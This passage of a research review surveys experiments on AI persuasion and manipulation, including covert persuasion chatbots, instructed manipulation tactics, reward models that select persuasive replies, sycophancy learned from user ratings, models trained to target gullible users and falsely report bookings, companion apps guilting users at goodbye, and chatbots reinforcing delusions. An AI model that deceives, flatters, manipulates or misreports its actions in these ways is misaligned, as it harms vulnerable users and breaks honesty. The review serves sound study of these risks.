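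The remaining 1.9 points are some evidence that people hadn't just been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear, since an effect of politeness shouldn't last ten months. How much the fading protects people depends on how long the persuader needs the effect to last. A campaign that talks to voters in January needs it to last until the election, but a fraudster needs it only until the bank transfer goes through.

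### Eight weeks of covert argument

An AI that people use every day could make up for the fading effects of persuasion by repeating its arguments, without telling people it was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this on 3,160 people. One group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

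The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations over the eight weeks, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimated that these shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points on a question with only two possible answers. The 21 points are the share of people who would change sides, so they aren't comparable with the 13 points in the expert trial, which measured movement along a scale.

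This is the best evidence so far against the fear that an everyday assistant could secretly reverse its users' political views. However, secrecy probably wasn't the covert chatbot's only disadvantage. It had to wait for users to bring up the policy, and most people don't often discuss economic policy with a chatbot. The open conversation raised the subject with everyone, and it came at the end of the period, so its effect had less time to fade. A covert chatbot with more social skill might steer a chat about rent or wages towards the policy and judge when to stop, but steering too often would risk revealing its purpose.

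Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. Their argument seems right for political opinions, but it's less reassuring for subjects that users raise constantly, such as what to buy or how to deal with a partner, where a chatbot with a hidden agenda would have many more chances to influence them.

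### Arguing back

People resist persuasion partly by arguing, and they seem to argue less with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments Tomaino ran with S. Jung in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some participants believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to a person. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against the opinion each participant gave at the start.

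Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In earlier pilot studies, people described AI as unable to hold a real opinion, or as having one fixed in advance. Tomaino argues that people see no point in trying to convince something they believe can't be convinced, so they defend their own views less.

Labels on written messages don't seem to have this effect. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, reports on an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert as the author, even though most readers believed the label. The two results are compatible because readers can't argue back and forth with a written message, so a label can't reduce how much they argue.

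Participants in the expert trial didn't know whether they were talking to an AI or a person, so an "AI" label can't explain the AI's lead. If Tomaino is right, a label might have increased that lead. The effect may be weaker for decisions with higher stakes than when to work out.

When targets argue less, a persuader has less evidence of how they are reacting. In typed chat, an objection is the clearest sign that a message hasn't persuaded someone, and a target who disagrees silently gives the persuader nothing to respond to. A good human persuader might notice the silence and ask about it. But a target who hasn't bothered to think of a counterargument is also easier to persuade, even for a persuader who doesn't understand them, and this seems to have mattered more in Tomaino's experiments.

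### Studies of manipulation

Most of the persuasion in these trials was open argument, even where some of the facts were wrong. In Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation itself, the largest set so far, Akbulut and colleagues had 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India make choices about public policy, investments or health supplements. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal in every conversation, such as getting the participant to put more money into a risky fund. The researchers also told it to use specific manipulative tactics with some participants, and with others they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive. A control group read information cards slanted toward the same choices.

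The tactics included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and making people doubt their own perception. An AI judge checked the policy conversations for these tactics and found at least one in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions called for manipulation, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

Gemini used more than three times as much manipulation when instructed to manipulate people, but this made no detectable difference to their views on policy, or to whether they would sign a petition or donate. The instructions did make people firmer in an investment preference they already leaned towards, and got more people to switch supplements. With or without the instructions, Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. Its advantage over the cards varied a good deal by subject, and was largest on investments and smallest on health.

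People changed their minds less in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more in those where it maligned other people or encouraged doubts about the participant's surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence of which tactics work. Gemini may have appealed to guilt because a participant was already resisting, in which case the resistance would explain both the appeal and its failure.

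The extra manipulation may have achieved so little for either of two reasons, which have opposite implications for the limiting argument. Appeals to fear and guilt depend on knowing the target, and Gemini had only a short typed chat to learn about each person. If its pressure failed for that reason, a system that read people better would be more dangerous. Alternatively, pressure from a stranger in a chat window may not work well, however perceptive the stranger is. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving the same tactics to a persuader that already knew each participant's worries, but that would be hard to do ethically. Ethical limits are also why the existing experiments could put only small bonuses and invented products at stake.

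Lying has worked much better than pressure. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with an AI about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The AI argued either for or against the theory, and its instructions allowed it to lie. It raised belief about as readily as it lowered it, although more people made large changes when it argued against the theory. People who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and trusted AI more afterwards.

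That is manipulation in the sense of deceiving people, and like honest persuasion, it works by supplying what look like good reasons. It needs very little insight into the target. The expert trial supports this, since inaccurate claims there were about as closely linked to persuasion as accurate ones. How often a persuader got things wrong was also almost unrelated to whether people felt lied to (a correlation of 0.05), which fits people's poor scores on lie-detection tests.

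The remedies that worked against the lies also addressed accuracy rather than social skill. Telling the model to use only accurate information sharply reduced its ability to promote the theories, and one model, GPT-5.2, refused to promote them almost every time. Correcting the false claims afterwards reversed the effect. But victims have to find out about the lies before anyone can correct them, and a system that deceives people for its own ends, or for its operator's, won't tell them.

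## Whether tailoring, listening and training make persuasion stronger

If reading people matters for persuasion, persuaders who know more about a target or pay closer attention to them should change more minds. Fixed tailoring, which uses information collected before the conversation, has usually brought small gains. There is much less evidence on adapting to the target's reactions during the conversation.

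### Personal data compared with other changes

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports the largest experiments on fixed tailoring. About 42,000 British adults, many of whom took part more than once, discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, covering 707 issues in total. The researchers randomly varied which model people talked to, its instructions, whether it had extra training in persuasion and whether it had personal data about them. The table shows how much each change added to the persuasive effect.

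| Change | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal data | 0.4 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to open models | 2.3 |
| Adding a reward model to leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, not the August 2024 one | 3.5 |

The personal data always included the participant's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. In the later studies, it also included nine facts such as age, party and trust in AI. The researchers put the data in the model's instructions and used it in training, but no method added more than 1 point to the persuasive effect, which was 8.5 points without personal data.

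This comparison probably understates how much knowing about a person helps persuade them, because the models without personal data could still read everything the participant typed. Someone who opposes a tax because it would hurt their shop will probably mention the shop. The personal data could help only with what participants didn't reveal in the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

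The small gain may also mean that people mostly respond to the same arguments. If one argument works best on everyone, even a perfect profile of the target wouldn't help. The researchers favour this explanation, at least for political issues.

Model size mattered more, but developers' choices in post-training could outweigh it. The newer version of GPT-4o in the table was more persuasive than the older one, though the two are thought to be the same size. It was also more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which are probably much larger.

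### How a reward model chooses a reply

Some sceptics, as described earlier, think that persuasion is too hard to measure for developers to train it. The reward model in these experiments is a direct test of that claim. It is a second language model that predicts how persuasive a reply will be, and it works like this:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade someone, with the person's opinion before and after.
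2. They trained another copy of GPT-4o to predict, from a conversation up to a given point, how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model writes at least 12 possible replies to the person's latest message (20 in the last study).
4. The reward model scores each one, and the person sees only the reply with the highest score.
5. When the person answers, the process starts again with the longer conversation.

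The reward model can learn from tens of thousands of conversations which kinds of message tend to come before a large shift, even though a single conversation can't show which message worked.

According to the preprint of *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B from about 6 points to 9. That made Llama, which is small enough to run on a laptop, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

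Leading commercial models gained much less. The researchers suggest that these models give more consistent replies, which leaves the reward model less to choose from. A simple calculation shows how this would reduce the gain. Suppose that replies vary in persuasiveness with a standard deviation of σ, and that the reward model's scores correlate with true persuasiveness at r. If both follow a normal distribution, picking the best of 12 replies gains about 1.63rσ on average, and picking the best of 20 gains about 1.87rσ. Going from 12 replies to 20 therefore increases the gain by only about 15%, whereas halving σ halves it.

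The researchers also tried a simpler kind of training, in which the open models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, but it produced no detectable gain. One likely reason is that many of those conversations succeeded because the person was easy to persuade. A reward model also learns from the failures, so it has a better chance of distinguishing the effect of the message from how persuadable the person was.

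It isn't clear whether the reward model learned to read people or only what works on most of them. It scores replies using the whole conversation, so it could give higher scores to replies that suit the person. Using it also led the open models to make 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. In these experiments, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points of persuasion, so the added claims would explain only about a third of a point of the 2.3-point gain. Each claim may add more persuasion for models that make few of them, but better timing, better arguments or a better fit to the person could still explain some of the gain.

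Persuasion can be trained. The researchers measured the gain on new people, so the models hadn't just learned to score well with the reward model. At nine minutes each, the training conversations took about 8,400 hours of people's time, which a company could easily afford. Some kinds of persuasion may still be hard to train. The researchers trained the reward model on opinions measured right after a typed chat. A developer who wanted lasting changes of mind, or large payments, would have to wait for those results, and the payments would be rare.

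Training on simulated targets avoids the wait. Liu and colleagues rewarded the persuader for progress from one message to the next. After every message, a program questioned the model playing the target, out of the persuader's sight, and measured how likely that model was to give each answer. This gives separate feedback on each message, which is hard to get from people without interrupting them.

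### The cost in accuracy

An AI fact-checker, which the researchers compared with professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. Most of the changes that made models more persuasive lowered that figure:

- The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from open models by about 2 percentage points.
- Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its share from 78% to 62%.
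- That version's share was also about 13 points lower than the older version's.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training moved people by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points if they had disagreed at the start. In those conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims probably didn't make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to make things up, its claims became slightly less accurate, but it didn't persuade people any better. More likely, the models made false claims because they had to produce many relevant facts and ran short of true ones. The reward model didn't penalize false claims, because it scored replies only on their predicted persuasiveness.

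### GPT-4 in debates

A smaller experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit from personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate a social or political question for ten minutes, against either GPT-4 or another person. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. The table shows how much the odds of agreeing more with the opponent differed from the odds when the opponent was a person who saw no personal data.

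| Opponent | Change in odds | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81% | Yes |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +22% | No |
| Person with personal data | −16% | No |

Salvi and colleagues originally reported that GPT-4 also did significantly better with personal data than without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) fixed a calculation error in September 2026, and that difference is no longer significant. Personal data raised the odds of a participant ending up above a given point on the scale by an estimated 49%, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a 3% reduction to a 128% increase. A 49% increase in the odds would raise a 50% chance to about 60%.

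The two studies may be consistent. The debate study had only 150 debates of each type, and a gain as small as the one in the British experiments is well within its range of plausible results.

If the benefit really was larger in the debates, their format could explain it. GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences in each of three rounds, so it had room for very few arguments, and a hint about which ones to choose may have helped more. The participants also argued for a randomly assigned side, so their messages revealed less about what they really thought, and a profile could add more.

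Salvi and colleagues found no difference in style between GPT-4's arguments with and without personal data. They suspect the data changed which issues GPT-4 raised. That kind of tailoring requires some idea of what matters to people of a certain age or political affiliation, but no attention to how a particular person is reacting.

### When tailoring misses

Results from single messages have been mixed too. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found that messages GPT-4 tailored to people's demographics were no more persuasive than its general ones, however many facts about them it used. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) cautioned that they had tested only one model and one way of instructing it, and that their result might be a lower bound on the effect of tailoring.

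In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) also tested messages tailored to the wrong kind of person. In two experiments, about 1,300 Americans in total read short posts asking for donations to cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were general, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and others were tailored to the reader's opposite. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might get a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

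In the first experiment, correctly tailored posts raised no more money than general ones, and wrongly tailored posts raised the least. In the second, correctly tailored posts received 13.7% of the bonus, general ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. A more informative measure is how persuasive people found the posts written by GPT-4.5. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the general posts 4.94 in the second experiment, the correctly tailored ones 4.93 and the wrongly tailored ones 4.55. By that measure, tailoring did not help even when it was correct, and it made posts less persuasive when it was wrong. Real mistakes would usually be milder, though, since a profile is seldom wrong about everything.

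The kind of information a persuader has probably matters more than the amount. Knowing someone's age and politics is a poor substitute for knowing their preferences about the decision they face. In one experiment in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, o3 succeeded far more often when it could see those preferences.

Tailoring may also have effects that a single conversation can't show. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people asked a chatbot for advice every day for five days. Some of the chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had answers from a survey. Several changes in how people interacted with the chatbots came mainly from repeated use, with or without personalisation, but personalisation affected how people sought advice and shared information. That could matter to a persuader, who depends on what people are willing to reveal.

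### Adapting during the conversation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, built a persuader that changes its approach during a conversation. It plays a fire service operator who has to persuade people by text to leave their homes as a wildfire approaches. One resident doesn't want to stop working, and another is looking after someone else's children. Before each message, the system uses the resident's recent replies to estimate which of several persuasion styles is most likely to end in an evacuation. It learned to do this from earlier successful and unsuccessful conversations. GPT-4o-mini then writes the message in the chosen style.

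The researchers compared it with GPT-4o-mini on its own and with a version that could look up examples from earlier conversations. The table shows how often each persuaded the resident to leave.

| Who played the residents | Adaptive system | Plain model | Model with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first simulation | 63% | 81% | 78% |
| People | 79% | 74% | 68% |
| AI, revised simulation | 92% | 88% | 78% |

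With people, the adaptive system did only slightly better than the plain model, succeeding in 44 out of 54 conversations compared with 42. The percentages are instead averages across nine characters, some of whom were played by only two or three participants. The revised simulation adds little support, because the researchers changed both the simulated residents and the adaptive system after seeing the results with people.

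In the revised simulation, an operator that stuck to a style that didn't suit the resident succeeded only 51% of the time, while one that chose a style at random for each message succeeded 69% to 78% of the time. Varying the style therefore protected fairly well against misreading the resident, even if the operator ignored the replies.

All three AI operators succeeded less often when people behaved unexpectedly. Their success rates were 77% to 84% when participants behaved roughly as the character descriptions suggested, but only 47% to 60% when participants made new demands or otherwise departed from the script. One character, a van driver stranded with elderly passengers, needed a vehicle. The AI operators often sounded helpful but never firmly arranged one. They persuaded the driver 50% of the time, compared with 93% for human operators in an earlier study, although the human operators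 were talking to an experimenter who played recorded lines.

In half of the conversations in *Sensed but Not Told*, a small virtual-reality experiment, the chatbot received the person's heart rate and pupil size, with instructions to infer the person's state and choose its tone accordingly. People moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of those conversations and in 26% of the others. The average shift towards its position was 0.57 points larger, on a seven-point scale, when the chatbot had this data.

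That is nearly 10% of the scale, whereas personal data moved people by less than 0.5% in the British experiments. But the estimate is very imprecise, with plausible values from about 1% to 18% of the scale. The chatbot also asked questions less often when it had the measurements, in 68% of its replies compared with 92% without them. That difference may have had nothing to do with reading people, and perhaps they simply found a more assertive chatbot more convincing.

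A better comparison would be to give the chatbot the same instructions every time, but sometimes another person's heart rate. If it persuaded people just as well with the wrong heart rate, the measurements would not be the reason for its success.

### Feeling heard

Many people who persuade for a living believe that listening is the key to changing minds. In *Listen for a change?*, Santoro, Broockman and colleagues (2025) tested this by having professional canvassers talk to 1,485 Americans about unauthorised immigration in video calls of about ten minutes. The researchers separately randomised whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether the canvasser listened attentively to the participant's opinions without judging them.

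The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effect was still there five weeks later. Good listening made people think better of the canvasser and consider the subject more carefully, but the story was just as persuasive without good listening.

This is strong evidence that making people feel heard isn't enough to persuade them, but much weaker evidence about the effect of reading their reactions. The mediator in Stokoe's recording succeeded by changing the offer. If the mediator had instead listened warmly, told the caller how stressful the situation sounded and proposed the meeting with the neighbour again, the caller might have felt understood and still refused. Santoro and colleagues varied how well the canvassers listened, not whether they used what they heard to choose a different story. All the canvassers could also see and hear the other person, so even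 the poor listeners may have noticed a frown and adjusted.

Telling an AI to listen first has not worked well either. One set of instructions in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* imitated deep canvassing, in which the persuader draws out the other person's views before making any argument. Models with these instructions were less persuasive than models simply told to be as persuasive as they could. The conversations had at most ten turns, so a model that spent several of them asking questions had fewer left for arguments. The researchers add that the technique may suit human persuaders better than AI, because people may not believe that a machine cares about their answers.

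### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet measured how much a persuader gains from responding to someone's reactions as they happen. Comparing a conversation with a fixed message, as studies usually do, can't isolate this gain, because people in a conversation also pay attention for longer and get their questions answered. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) compared fixed statements, ordinary debates with a chatbot and debates with a chatbot that had personal information. This separates the effect of conversation from the effect of personal information, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit of conversation comes from adapting to people's reactions.

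Adaptation might help most in speech, but there is even less evidence about it. Moore and colleagues had 24 people talk aloud with an AI persuader, and this changed their views more than a control conversation did. But the persuader received only a transcript, so it could not adapt to how people sounded.

A good experiment would have the same AI persuade two groups of people, using messages of the same length with about the same number of claims. It would acknowledge what each person had just said, so that both groups felt equally heard. In one group, the AI would choose each new argument based on the person's reactions. In the other, it would choose all its arguments beforehand, using only the reasons the person gave at the start. Any difference in persuasion would come from adapting to reactions. A spoken version could separately test the effect of hearing the person's tone of voice, by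 giving the AI either their real voice or the same words in a flat synthetic one.

If the shifts in people's opinions have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in the earlier example, the experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to detect a gain of 1 point. The teams that ran the largest trials could recruit that many. It would be harder to run the experiment on people with a strong reason to resist, although adapting might matter most with them.

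## What chatbots in everyday use show about influence and its reach

A chatbot with millions of users can influence people without reading any one of them well. Its developer can learn from users as a group which kinds of replies people like, and the chatbot can then give those to everyone. A long relationship can also make up for clumsiness in a single conversation. The evidence on this comes from more realistic settings than the persuasion trials, but it is much harder to interpret.

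### Flattery learned from ratings

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. This tendency to please people at the expense of honesty or good advice is usually called sycophancy.

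OpenAI's account explains how user ratings can produce sycophancy. In one stage of post-training, a model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

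A small preference is enough for this to happen. Suppose 60% of people who rate a frank reply like it, and 65% of people who rate a flattering one do. By the statistical standards used earlier, about 1,500 ratings of each kind of reply would usually reveal the difference. OpenAI put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week, so ChatGPT would collect 50,000 ratings a week even if only one user in 10,000 left one. A model trained on ratings can therefore learn which kinds of reply people like without inferring anything about the person who gave each rating.

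Judging a model by continued use can also reward flattery. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and usage patterns with those of other users. If flattery brings people back, it improves the new version's results. The users who tried the April update seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage, and it gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns.

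This looks like a by-product of trying to please people. OpenAI wanted users to like the answers, and nothing in its account suggests that anyone wanted to change users' beliefs. The account is OpenAI's own, but the company was admitting a mistake, which makes the account more believable.

### Treating susceptible users differently

Training on approval can also teach a model to treat some users worse than others. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users.

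In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whom the researchers called gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The model could tell gameable users from the others because each user came with a written background, which implied that gameable users were gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot and that the others were independent. The effect persisted when the background didn't mention gullibility, so the model could apparently use other differences between the groups. This is an easy kind of social reading. Each therapy conversation contained only one reply from the chatbot, so it had no reactions to notice.

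Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't distinguish the model trained with 2% gameable users from the original. Some remedies also backfired. In another setting, where the model had learned to tell users it had booked their trip when the booking had failed, the researchers used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the assistant started talking users out of travelling.

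It is unclear whether this counts as intent. Nobody told the model to manipulate anyone. When the researchers had it reason in writing before replying, it sometimes described plans to manipulate the user, nearly always presenting them as being for the user's own good. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not show how the model reached its reply. Their study also involved no real users, and they describe some of its settings as unrealistic. It seems likely that at least a small minority of people reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement, and if so, the result matters for real products.

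### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) reports 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people keep talking.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. The researchers did this 200 times per app and checked the final replies for emotional manipulation, such as trying to make the user feel guilty or hinting that the user would miss something.

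When simulated users said a standard goodbye after a short chat, 59% of replies from PolyBuzz were manipulative, compared with 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The average for these five apps was 37.4%. The sixth app, Flourish, is a wellness product from a public benefit corporation, and none of its replies were manipulative. The rates could be different for real people who have long relationships with the apps.

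The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion built on GPT-4. After the researchers told them to say goodbye, participants could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. The table shows what they did on average.

| The companion's reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 |
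| Says it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 1.46 | 55 |
| Says the user is leaving too early | 0.98 | 43 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 42 |

The paper reports up to 14 times more engagement, but the ratio is that large because very few messages follow a polite goodbye. In absolute terms, the best tactic gained about three messages and 80 seconds. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had replied to a manipulative message. In 75% of them, the person said again that they wanted to leave, and many were replying just to be polite.

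These tactics need almost no skill at reading people. The chatbot only has to notice that the user is saying goodbye, and De Freitas and colleagues could find farewells in real chats with a list of 60 common phrases. The most effective message works on nearly anyone who is curious. It worked at least as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it didn't depend on much of a relationship.

Clumsy tactics may drive users away. In a further experiment, people who read about a companion begging or grabbing said they would be more likely to stop using the app. The promise of one more thing to say had no such effect, even though it kept people longest. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a later summary of the research, De Freitas (2026) adds that people become less likely to stay out of curiosity once they notice the manipulative intent.

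The audit doesn't show that the companies intended any of this. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the replies came from developers' instructions, training or something else. Character.ai also lets users create characters, so a possessive reply may come from a character that a user wrote to be possessive. But the companies have a financial reason to keep such replies, and Flourish shows that a chatbot can avoid them.

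Longer relationships may give these appeals more force. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that they will work better on people who are more attached to their companion, but this hasn't been tested. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Participants described companions that claimed to need care, begged for love and pushed for sex that the user didn't want. One companion threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The study shows that some users experience this, but not how often, because the researchers recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their relationships online.

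### Reinforcing delusions

The most serious harms have come from conversations that lasted weeks or months. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. All 19 logs contained delusional thinking. About half involved invented scientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half the belief that the AI was sentient. One user died by suicide.

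The researchers had a language model label the messages. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and 37.5% told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21% of messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express romantic interest within the next three messages. The labels are rough, since in a sample they matched the majority view of human annotators only 78% of the time.

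A chatbot can reinforce a delusion in this way without understanding the user, simply by agreeing with and elaborating on what the user says. Good social reading should help it detect that someone is unwell and stop agreeing, so the harm is worse when a chatbot reads people poorly or fails to act on what it has read. When users mentioned suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases, and in about 10% they encouraged or assisted it.

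These conversations look mostly like a by-product of pleasing users. A persuader with a goal would usually push different people towards the same belief, whereas these users ended up with physics theories, new religions and love affairs. But conversations did continue for more than twice as many messages after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may both talk longer and become more romantic.

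Newer models do better, some much more than others. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave models 589 excerpts from 18 of these users' chats, had them write the next reply, and checked it for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient. The original replies had shown the behaviour being tested for 86% of the time. GPT-5.4 showed it 16% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 64% and a version of Grok 4.20 about 70%.

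GPT-4o, which wrote most of the original replies, scored only 50% when the researchers ran it again. They had chosen the excerpts because the original replies were harmful, so some of the apparent improvement in every model comes from that choice. The test also covers only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show whether a user who got a sceptical answer from GPT-5.4 would have calmed down, argued or gone to another chatbot.

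When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the replies got worse, failing to discourage self-harm 41% of the time, up from 30%. Safeguards that work in a short test may therefore weaken in the long relationships where a chatbot has the most influence.

### Scams that last for weeks

In scams, the intent to manipulate is obvious and comes from people. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes romance-baiting, in which criminals build a friendship or romance by text over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked inside these operations, most of them trafficking survivors forced to run the conversations. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards said workers used ChatGPT every day, for tasks such as translating and drafting replies.

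Researchers had 22 volunteers text two new acquaintances for a week to test whether AI could build trust by itself. The volunteers thought both were people, but one was an AI agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They trusted the AI more and sent it most of their messages. At the end, each acquaintance asked the volunteers to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the person.

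That is about ten volunteers against four, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. The AI and human acquaintances also recommended different apps, and the humans were university staff with six hours of training, not experienced criminals. Still, the AI kept up a friendship for a week and used it to get a small favour. Several volunteers praised it as a good listener, and its patience and constant attention may have mattered more than any insight into the volunteers.

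The last stage, taking the money, supports the limiting argument better than almost any other evidence from real use. Insiders said the operations give this stage to their most skilled people, which fits the idea that strong manipulation needs social skill. Gressel and colleagues expect skilled people to keep handling it even if AI takes over the earlier stages, because it requires improvisation, careful reading of emotional cues and quick responses to resistance.

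But the criminals' choice doesn't show what AI can do. They may be cautious because a mistake at that point wastes weeks of work. Insiders also said cost was the main barrier to further automation, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for a model.

The operations also need less skill because they choose their targets, dropping people who seem sceptical or reply rarely and concentrating on those who are lonely and trusting. If a skilled manipulator succeeded with 5% of the people they approached and a clumsy one with 0.5%, the clumsy one would get as many victims by approaching ten times as many people, which software makes cheap. In that case, a system's poor reading of people's reactions would protect a wary individual much more than it would protect the public.

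### Who already has people's attention

Influence at this scale still depends on people starting a conversation and staying in it. This is Simon's main reason for calm. He argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them, and that the experiments avoid this problem by paying people to talk to a chatbot. If 2% of voters agreed to a conversation that moved each of them by 13 points, average opinion among all voters would move by only about a quarter of a point.

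A cost estimate cited by Simon supports this. It puts the cost of persuading one voter at $48 to $75 with a chatbot, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. The saving is only a quarter to a half, even though the chatbot's conversation costs almost nothing, presumably because most of the money goes on reaching people.

People already talk to chatbots every day without being paid, so the company that runs an assistant doesn't have to interrupt them the way a political campaign does. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, from the think tank CFG, points out that suggested prompts and follow-up questions make it easy to start a conversation and keep it going. An assistant that speaks to the same person again the next day can also renew an effect that would otherwise fade.

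Stored memories add to this. ChatGPT's memory feature draws on everything a user has typed, according to an essay in the online magazine Persuasion. Stokoe's mediator had to infer the caller's objection, while an assistant might already have it stored because the caller had complained about the neighbour last month. Personal data added little to political persuasion in the trials, but a system like the one Williams and colleagues trained could use memories to pick out susceptible users. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, although it had no evidence that this happened generally.

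Simon's argument therefore applies well to outsiders, such as campaigns and most scammers, but poorly to whoever controls an assistant that people already use. Access isn't enough by itself, though. The eight-week covert experiment barely moved opinions on a policy that users seldom discussed. This limit doesn't apply to companion chatbots, because the relationship they are meant to prolong is the subject of the conversation.

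Users can also leave, which limits crude manipulation. It limits flattery much less, since few people stop using an app because it praised them. Leaving also becomes harder as people come to store their memories in the app or have a partner there.

### What chat logs can't settle

None of the evidence from real users shows how often chatbots cause harm. The 19 people in the delusion study came forward, many through a support group, because something had gone wrong. The researchers also left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so every log they studied was bound to contain them.

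The study also had no comparison group. If one person in 10,000 developed a delusion each year for unrelated reasons, ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 would have included about 50,000 such people, and many would have told the chatbot about it. To find out whether chatbots add to that number, researchers would need to compare similar people who used different chatbots, or none. They would also need to know whether flattery is as common in heavy users' chats when nothing goes wrong.

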